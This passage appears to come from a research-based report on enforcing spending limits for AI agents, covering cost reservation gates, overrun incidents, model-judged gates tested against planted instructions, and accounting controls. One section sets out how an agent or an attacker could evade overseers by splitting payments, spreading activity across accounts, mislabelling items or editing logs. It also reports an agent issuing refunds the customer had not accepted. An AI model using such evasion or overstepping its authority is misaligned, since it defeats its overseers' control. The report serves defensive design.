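| Agent B requests up to $30; the gate refuses | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| Agent A's purchase costs $22 | $82 | $0 | $18 |
| Agent B requests up to $15; the gate reserves it | $82 | $15 | $3 |

The difficult case is a purchase whose outcome is unknown, for example because the connection failed after the request went out. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that releases a reservation only if it can establish that the action never started. Otherwise it charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better figure, and it doesn't automatically repeat the action. In *TrustBound*, if an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget and the company then withdraws the allowance, the $300 likewise stays reserved because the agent may already have spent it.

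Reserving money limits actual spending only if the party making the charges stays within the reserved amount. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a ledger reserves money for each payment instruction, but the guarantee depends on the payment provider keeping all charges, including fees and retries, within the instruction's limit.

The maximum cost of a fixed-price purchase is its price, but the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes, so software has to reserve enough for the worst case. The default method in *Token Budgets* reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. In one test with a budget of five cents, it allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest with almost a fifth of the money unspent. Counting the tokens exactly before each call made the estimates nearly exact but added about one to two seconds. Neither method gives a firm maximum for some reasoning models,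 because their providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

Many systems avoid estimating costs in advance by recording them afterwards. PayPal's gateway records the cost of a request when the response ends, so a user just below the limit can start another expensive request, or several at once. The cost limit in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) likewise stops the call after the one that crossed the limit. Spending can exceed such a limit by as much as the total cost of the requests in progress. The excess hardly matters for model calls that cost a few cents, but it does matter for $400 purchases.

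*Token Budgets* tested several ways to keep an agent stuck in a retry loop within a two-cent budget. Five existing set-ups exceeded the budget in all 30 of their runs. Two of them tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. The other three limited the number of steps, which doesn't limit the cost unless each step has a maximum price. In a related test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the budget. The study's own software, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the budget. Neither did a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates, so a single agent needs nothing more elaborate.

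### How agents overran their budgets

The 63 overruns in the *Token Budgets* catalogue come from public complaints about open-source agent software. The study selected 21 projects that either offered a budget setting or had a reported problem with runaway costs. Most had at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". This produced 110 entries: the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that developers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

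The study sorted all 110 entries by main cause. Retry loops were the largest group (27), followed by problems with seeing or recording costs (22). Prompts that kept growing and growing storage accounted for 13 entries each. In 12 cases the software had no adequate budget control, and 11 arose when an agent handed work to several others. A second person sorted the entries independently, and the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, so the exact counts are not very reliable.

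In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code when it got stuck in a loop. The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are, because the study looked for projects with cost problems. The study also found no case of someone stopping an overrun before any user paid for it, but a search of complaints would rarely turn one up.

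A correct running total would have limited the losses whatever their cause, as long as the cost figures were correct. Providers sometimes leave out usage data, for example when a user cancels a response halfway, and a counter that relies on those data will then undercount.

A counter for one quantity doesn't limit another. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) has a budget for model tokens, but a tool call may use none, so the gateway separately limits the number of calls, their duration and the size of their results. Without calling a model, it also stops agents that repeat the same call or make no progress.

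### Speed and failure in deployed gates

Checks in code take very little time. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model once to translate a written policy into rules that code can apply. The code took three microseconds per decision on average. A language model that checked decisions directly needed 347 calls across 250 simulated tasks, and the agent's success rate did not differ significantly between the two methods. The rules still depend on which model translates the policy. From the same policy, one model produced ten rules and another produced 15, one of which the software rejected.

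PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and added a median of four milliseconds per request in a benchmark that didn't include budget checks. If the gateway can't evaluate an active spending rule, it refuses the request. New budgets normally start in a "shadow mode" that records what they would have blocked but lets everything through, so that a badly written rule doesn't stop thousands of people from working.

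### Which rules a gate can enforce exactly

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which rules a gate can enforce exactly when it must decide before each action and cannot undo anything. Exact enforcement means that the gate stops every breach and never interferes with an agent that complies. This is possible if and only if every breach occurs at a definite point in the record and the gate can tell, from what it stores, whether the next action would reach that point.

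A spending cap meets both conditions, because the breach is the payment that takes the total over the cap. The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first, because the confirmation could still arrive at any later time. Software that can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate that has to decide immediately can't. A gate also can't enforce a minimum with no deadline, such as a minimum number of calls, because it can refuse an agent's calls but can't make the agent place them.

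Ray also examines whether software can analyse a set of rules before anyone uses them, for example to find out whether an agent could ever break them. If no agent could, whoever wrote the rules has probably made a mistake. No program can answer this question for every set of rules with two counters that can go down as well as up, because two such counters can imitate any computer program.

Daily caps and quotas are easier to analyse in advance, because each counter only goes up, belongs to one key (such as a recipient) and is compared with a fixed number. With a cap of 100, the analysis can treat all totals above 100 as the same, which leaves a limited number of cases. Recipients don't affect one another's counters, so checking one recipient is enough. Code can also enforce "refunds may not exceed sales", but that rule compares two counters, so the proof that software can analyse such limits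 in advance doesn't cover it. Any rule about days or minutes also needs a clock that the agent can't influence.

### What changes when a model has to judge

These guarantees depend on the gate correctly answering every question in the rule. For "never email personal data to an unapproved address", a model has to judge each email, and no gate can balance misses and false alarms better than the model's scores allow.

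Ray measured this balance on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come across planted malicious instructions. The same agent did 949 runs without a gate and 949 with each of two gates, one using a small model with 3 billion parameters and the other using one with 7 billion.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | none | 25.4% |
| 3-billion model | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
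| 7-billion model | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller model prevented most attacks, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger model's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

In another test, 23 models judged short instructions, and Ray set each model's threshold to guarantee that it missed at most 5% of violations. For every model, the only threshold that met this guarantee blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have had this result, because the test included only 35 violations and used half of them to set the threshold. With so few examples, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below about 5.3%.

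Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. The agent may stop, or it may try something else that breaks the rule, so logs from runs without a gate can't show how well a gate will work. When Ray compared 389 tasks with and without the larger model's gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it, but 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

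Repeated attempts don't weaken a cap enforced by a counter of recorded payments, because the total can't pass the cap however the agent responds. A model that judges each action can make a mistake on every new attempt. If it misses 10% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts ten violations has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

### Counting a model's refusals

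Claude Code's auto mode uses plain code to count the actions the model blocks, and hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page explains how the count works. Users can't change either threshold. The total accumulates throughout the session and resets only after it reaches twenty and triggers a pause. A block doesn't count if a separate safety check had refused to let the model judge the action.

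At the error rates Anthropic measured, false alarms alone would trigger the limit of twenty about once in 5,000 harmless actions. But if the model's errors are independent, its 17% miss rate gives an agent that attempts three actions beyond what the user allowed roughly a 43% chance of getting at least one through before the counter reaches three.

The count is also useless if nothing happens when it reaches the limit. Some automated runs have no user to ask. Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end such runs at the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so the number of attempts has no limit.

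Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it". Claude Code doesn't store this as a rule. The model rereads it in the transcript each time, and the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, because code enforces it in every mode. But a deny rule bans an action outright and doesn't count how often the agent has taken it.

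Even a count of attempts needs a clear definition. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), an agent may make ten attempts, and the software adds an eleventh row to the log when it stops the agent. Anyone who counted rows would wrongly conclude that the agent had exceeded its limit. The software therefore records in each row whether the agent ran.

### Deciding whether an item counts

Code can't decide whether a dinner with a client counted as entertainment. It also can't apply a per-recipient cap correctly without data on which accounts belong to the same recipient.

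A company can sometimes avoid the judgement by changing the rule. For example, it could cap all payments to restaurants and theatres, which code can enforce exactly using the business category in the payment record. But the cap would include a working lunch and leave out a round of golf.

If the company keeps its original rule, a person or a model has to label each payment, and the code uses those labels to enforce the cap. Suppose the cap on entertainment is $500 and the model labels a $120 dinner as travel. The agent can then spend $620 on entertainment while the counter correctly shows $500 in payments labeled entertainment.

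## How could someone exploit an overseer's weakness with numbers, and what defends against it?

An agent can spend $620 on entertainment under a $500 cap because a model misclassified a dinner as travel, or because someone deliberately described it as travel. The deception could come from the person who runs the agent, an outsider who has planted instructions for it, or the agent itself, if it pursues a goal its owner didn't give it.

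The table lists four ways to exploit an overseer's weakness with numbers. In most of the evidence about AI, researchers staged the violation, so the evidence shows that a weakness exists but not that agents exploit it unprompted.

| Opening | Main defence | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Each action stays under a limit | A check on the total | Monitors had trouble recognising split payments that researchers staged |
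| The actions go through several accounts or time windows | Linked identities, overlapping windows | People have spread their use of an AI service over thousands of accounts; for agents this is an inference |
| Someone influences the record or the labels | Logs the agent can't write to, recounts from the source | An agent program's own log failed to reveal staged omissions; that an agent would cause them to lower a total is an inference |
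| The total stays where the overseer miscounts | Exact counters, safety margins | Researchers have measured the counting errors; deliberate use of them is an inference |

### The law on split bank deposits

Banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. The *Notice to Customers* from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, explains that US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Handling that much cash is legal, and the report doesn't accuse the customer of anything. The Treasury may raise the threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

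Customers could easily avoid a threshold that applied only to single transactions, so banks also have to add transactions together. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's US branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. In one of FinCEN's examples, a man who sold his truck for $15,000 in cash deposits $7,500 in the morning and $7,500 with a different employee later that day. The bank has to report the deposits if it knows that both are his.

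But the total resets to zero every business day. In another example, a woman cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday. Neither day's total exceeds $10,000, so the aggregation rule doesn't require a report.

The law covers this gap with a separate rule that makes the splitting itself a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to "structure" transactions to evade the report. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The statute also forbids causing a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement.

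Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986. Before that, federal appeals courts in several circuits did not consider it one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. The duty to report falls on the bank, not the customer, so a customer who kept every deposit small could argue that nobody had broken a rule.

The offence depends on purpose, which is harder to prove than a total. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had bought cashier's cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but the court held that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. It noted that people may split deposits for harmless reasons, such as fear that the bank's report will attract burglars. Congress removed this requirement later that year, so intent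 to evade the report is now enough.

Amounts close to the threshold don't prove that purpose. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for bank examiners, advises against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday has split a larger sum. The bank should look into the account's history first. FinCEN (2025) and four other federal regulators confirmed that a series of transactions near $10,000 doesn't by itself oblige a bank to report suspicious activity.

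A company can divide the work the same way for its agents, with code enforcing the total and suspicious patterns going to a person. Its task is easier than a bank's in one respect, because it can make a cap cover any period and every account it controls, and then refuse a payment without asking why the agent wanted to make it. But there is no obvious equivalent of the threat of prison for an agent, so the company relies more on the check itself.

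### Actions that each stay under a limit

The clearest AI evidence comes from the split-payment test described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated harmful transfers barely more suspicious than harmless ones when the logs were long. The researchers had written the split payments into the logs. Kurady and colleagues cite a related experiment in which each subtask passed several safety classifiers, although the whole plan broke security rules. That experiment concerned security constraints, not amounts.

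A limit on single actions can also lead an agent to take smaller improper actions without any attempt to deceive. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked a customer-support agent for an immediate refund of $1,200. When the refund tool had no limit, the agent paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When software limited each refund to $500, no larger refund went through, but in nine of 60 trials the agent paid a smaller refund that the customer had not agreed to accept.

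A cap on total refunds per customer would stop several refunds of $500 from adding up to $1,200. It would not have prevented any of these nine refunds, because each was within the limit and none was part of a series. The paper suggests preventing them with another rule that requires the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation.

### Several accounts, agents or days

A running total that covers only one account can miss a violation spread across several. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three other AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a count for any one account would have shown only a tiny part of the activity. The laboratories were outside customers, so this doesn't show that an AI agent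 would spread its own actions in the same way.

To add up activity across accounts, the overseer has to know which ones belong together. Banks face the same problem. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. A bank that knows the same person made both deposits has to report $11,000. The guidance presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can still link them if, for example, they share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses.

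A company that oversees its own agents issues their accounts, so it can record in advance who is responsible for each one and keep a total for that person or team. Totals for recipients are harder to keep, because two suppliers with different names may have the same owner. The company will keep two totals instead of one if it misses this connection, while connecting suppliers by mistake can lead it to block payments to one that has received very little.

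Separate overseers can also miss a total that is split between them, even if they make no mistakes about identity. A money-transfer company once asked FinCEN about a customer who had handed cash to two of its outlets on the same day, for a total of more than $10,000. Neither outlet knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. Two monitors that each read only one agent's log would miss the combined total in the same way, so they need a shared counter that receives both agents' payments.

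Dividing the budget in advance also works when one agent hands work to another. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's.

An agent can also exploit the moment when a time window resets. With a cap of $800 per calendar week, it can spend $720 from Friday to Sunday and another $720 from Monday to Wednesday. As with calls per minute, a sliding window closes this gap, here by always totaling the last seven days.

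A longer window catches slower spending, but it also adds up more ordinary activity. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) tells banks to look for transactions split over several days as well as within one. It doesn't prescribe a window for every bank, because how much a bank monitors should depend on its risks. A company could similarly combine a daily cap with a rolling monthly one, and base the monthly cap on what its agents normally need.

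### Who writes the record and the labels?

An exact total is of little use if the agent can edit the log entries behind it. Most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends that only the software running the agent should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should either prevent changes to old entries or make those changes visible.

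A hash chain is a common way to reveal changes to a log. For each new entry, software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. If an outside party keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, nobody can rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. But the chain can't reveal a payment that was never logged, because the fingerprints still match without it.

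In an experiment described in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), whose recorder also uses a hash chain, accordingly claims only to protect the events that reach the recorder, not to capture every event.

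As a result, genuine records from the agent's side can prove a breach but can't prove compliance. If genuine payment records add up to $600, the agent has broken a $500 cap, even if other records are missing. If they add up to $400, the agent may still have broken the cap with a $150 payment that isn't in the log.

A company therefore needs at least one record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the payment provider or the mail server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes log protection in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

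An agent can also influence a total without changing the log, because it often writes the text that an overseer uses to classify an item. If the agent files a client dinner under "travel", an overseer that reads only this description will probably leave the dinner out of the entertainment total. An overseer that uses the restaurant's receipt to classify the payment depends less on the agent's wording. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what Claude Code's overseer reads.

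The remedy for the insurer's disappearing exceptions is to recount from the original evidence. This also works against deliberate mislabelling, as long as someone classifies each item again.

### Totals close to the limit

Some counting errors in models are regular, such as answers that are exactly 100 too low. In principle, an agent could exceed a limit by the amount its overseer tends to undercount. This is the most speculative of the threats, because none of the monitor tests described so far included an agent that tried this.

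When a quantity is recorded, an exact counter removes the opportunity to exploit an overseer's weakness with numbers. An agent that spends $499 under a $500 cap has complied, and being close to a limit is no more evidence of wrongdoing here than it is with bank deposits. An agent told to use its whole budget should finish near the cap.

The counter's code can still be wrong. An early version of the software in *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent with a $100 budget could pass on −$50 and end up with $150. That version also kept running after the dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both errors. A company can find such mistakes by testing the counter with negative amounts, with totals exactly at the limit and with a budget that has reached zero.

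When the overseer has to judge a quantity, the alarm still needs to be set below the limit to allow for the overseer's errors. Ray shows that a guarantee measured on ordinary cases may not hold if someone can alter the text the overseer reads, and that the threshold then needs a further margin for how far the attacker can shift the model's score. A company that can't estimate this shift doesn't know how large to make the margin, which is another reason to keep the agent's own descriptions away from the overseer.

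### Controls from accounting

Accountants have long had to check totals from people who might make mistakes or steal. Several of their controls need no language model and work whether or not an error is deliberate.

*Separation of duties* means that the person who makes payments doesn't also approve them, keep the books or check the balance. In an AI system, the agent that requests a payment should not be able to write the log, label the payment or choose which days someone will recount. In *Concordat*, for example, the model can request an approval, but only an approver outside the model can grant it. A second copy of the same model is a less independent checker than a second person, because both copies may make the same misjudgement.

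*Control totals* show whether a set of records has arrived complete. Suppose a payment system sends the overseer a batch of payments and separately reports that there are 140, totaling $31,260. If the overseer's software finds 139 payments totaling $31,020, one payment of $240 is missing, and the software should stop before anyone draws conclusions from the batch. This check would catch the blocks that models dropped when copying long sequences, as long as software does the counting instead of the model. It wouldn't catch a payment that was already missing when the payment system computed its totals.

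*Reconciliation* compares two records entry by entry. A payment on the bank statement but not in the agent's log suggests that the log is missing an entry. A payment in the log but not on the statement may have failed or never existed. Comparing only the totals can miss these problems, since a missing $80 payment and an invented $80 payment cancel out.

Comparing records also protects an agent from sellers that try to cheat it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models would pay dishonest charges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine. Repeat charges and prices above the listed price made up 112 of the 141 scams the study recorded. A program could catch both kinds by checking each charge against earlier receipts and the price list.

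Reconciliation helps less with quantities that depend on judgment. A company can use a mail server's records to check that the overseer received all 10,000 replies an agent sent, but no outside record lists which replies were rude.

A *surprise count* is a check at a time that the people who handle the money can't predict, such as a shop owner counting a till in the middle of a shift. For agents, the equivalent is a random recount from the original evidence.

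### How much a random recount can find

Suppose a company looks back over 90 days of activity in 40 agent accounts, or 3,600 account-days. On 60 of those account-days, an agent broke its daily limit and the regular overseer missed it. The company selects each account-day for a recount with a probability of 5%, so it recounts about 180.

Each violating day has a 95% chance of escaping selection. If the selections are independent and the recounts are accurate, the chance of finding at least one violation is

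1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. On average the recount finds only three of the 60 violating days, but one is enough to show that the regular overseer is missing violations and to justify a fuller check.

The method works much less well when violations are rare. If there are ten violating days, the same recount has only a 40% chance of finding at least one, and if there is just one, the chance is 5%. The company would have to recount about 26% of all account-days to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten. A recount that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of full compliance. In the example, the company could be about 95% confident that there were fewer than 60 violating days.

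The company has to select individual account-days. If it instead recounted every day on 5% of the accounts, and all 60 violations were on one account, it would have only a 5% chance of selecting that account. It also has to keep the selection secret until the day is over, because an agent that knew which days would be recounted could break the rule only on the others.

Recounts of judged quantities can also be wrong. If the people or models recounting overlook a fifth of the violating days they examine, the chance of finding at least one of the 60 falls from 95% to about 91%. That chance could fall much further if they recount from the agent's own summary instead of the original evidence.

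### When the arithmetic is right and the total is wrong

Kurady and colleagues list several ways that problems in the record can make even an exact recount fail, all of which can happen by accident. The table uses invented amounts for an agent that may pay each supplier at most $500 a day.

| Failure | Accidental cause | True total | Total in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted evidence | A clean-up step mistakes an $80 payment for a test and deletes it | $520 | $440 |
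| Duplicate | A retry records the same $80 payment twice | $440 | $520 |
| Wrong identity match | The log lists one supplier under two names | $520 | $300 and $220 |
| Extraction error | Software reads $180 on a scanned invoice as $130 | $520 | $470 |
| Missing telemetry | A payment tool sends no record of an $80 payment | $520 | $440 |

The duplicate leads to a false accusation, and each of the other failures hides a breach. Counting more accurately would not help with any of them. For example, recounting the log cannot recover evidence that was deleted from it.

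A bank statement would reveal the deleted payment, the duplicate, the misread amount and the payment without a record. It might not reveal the identity error, because the supplier may have two bank accounts under two names. To find that error, the company needs other information, such as a shared address or tax number.

Records from different systems can also arrive late or out of order, and their clocks may disagree, so a payment made just before midnight can end up in the wrong day's total. Kurady and colleagues point out that checks on incomplete records are sometimes inconclusive. Suppose the log shows $440 in payments to a supplier and one further payment with no amount. If code limits each payment to $100, the true total is between $440 and $540. The overseer can't tell whether the agent broke the $500 cap, so it should report the case as undecided until someone finds the missing amount.
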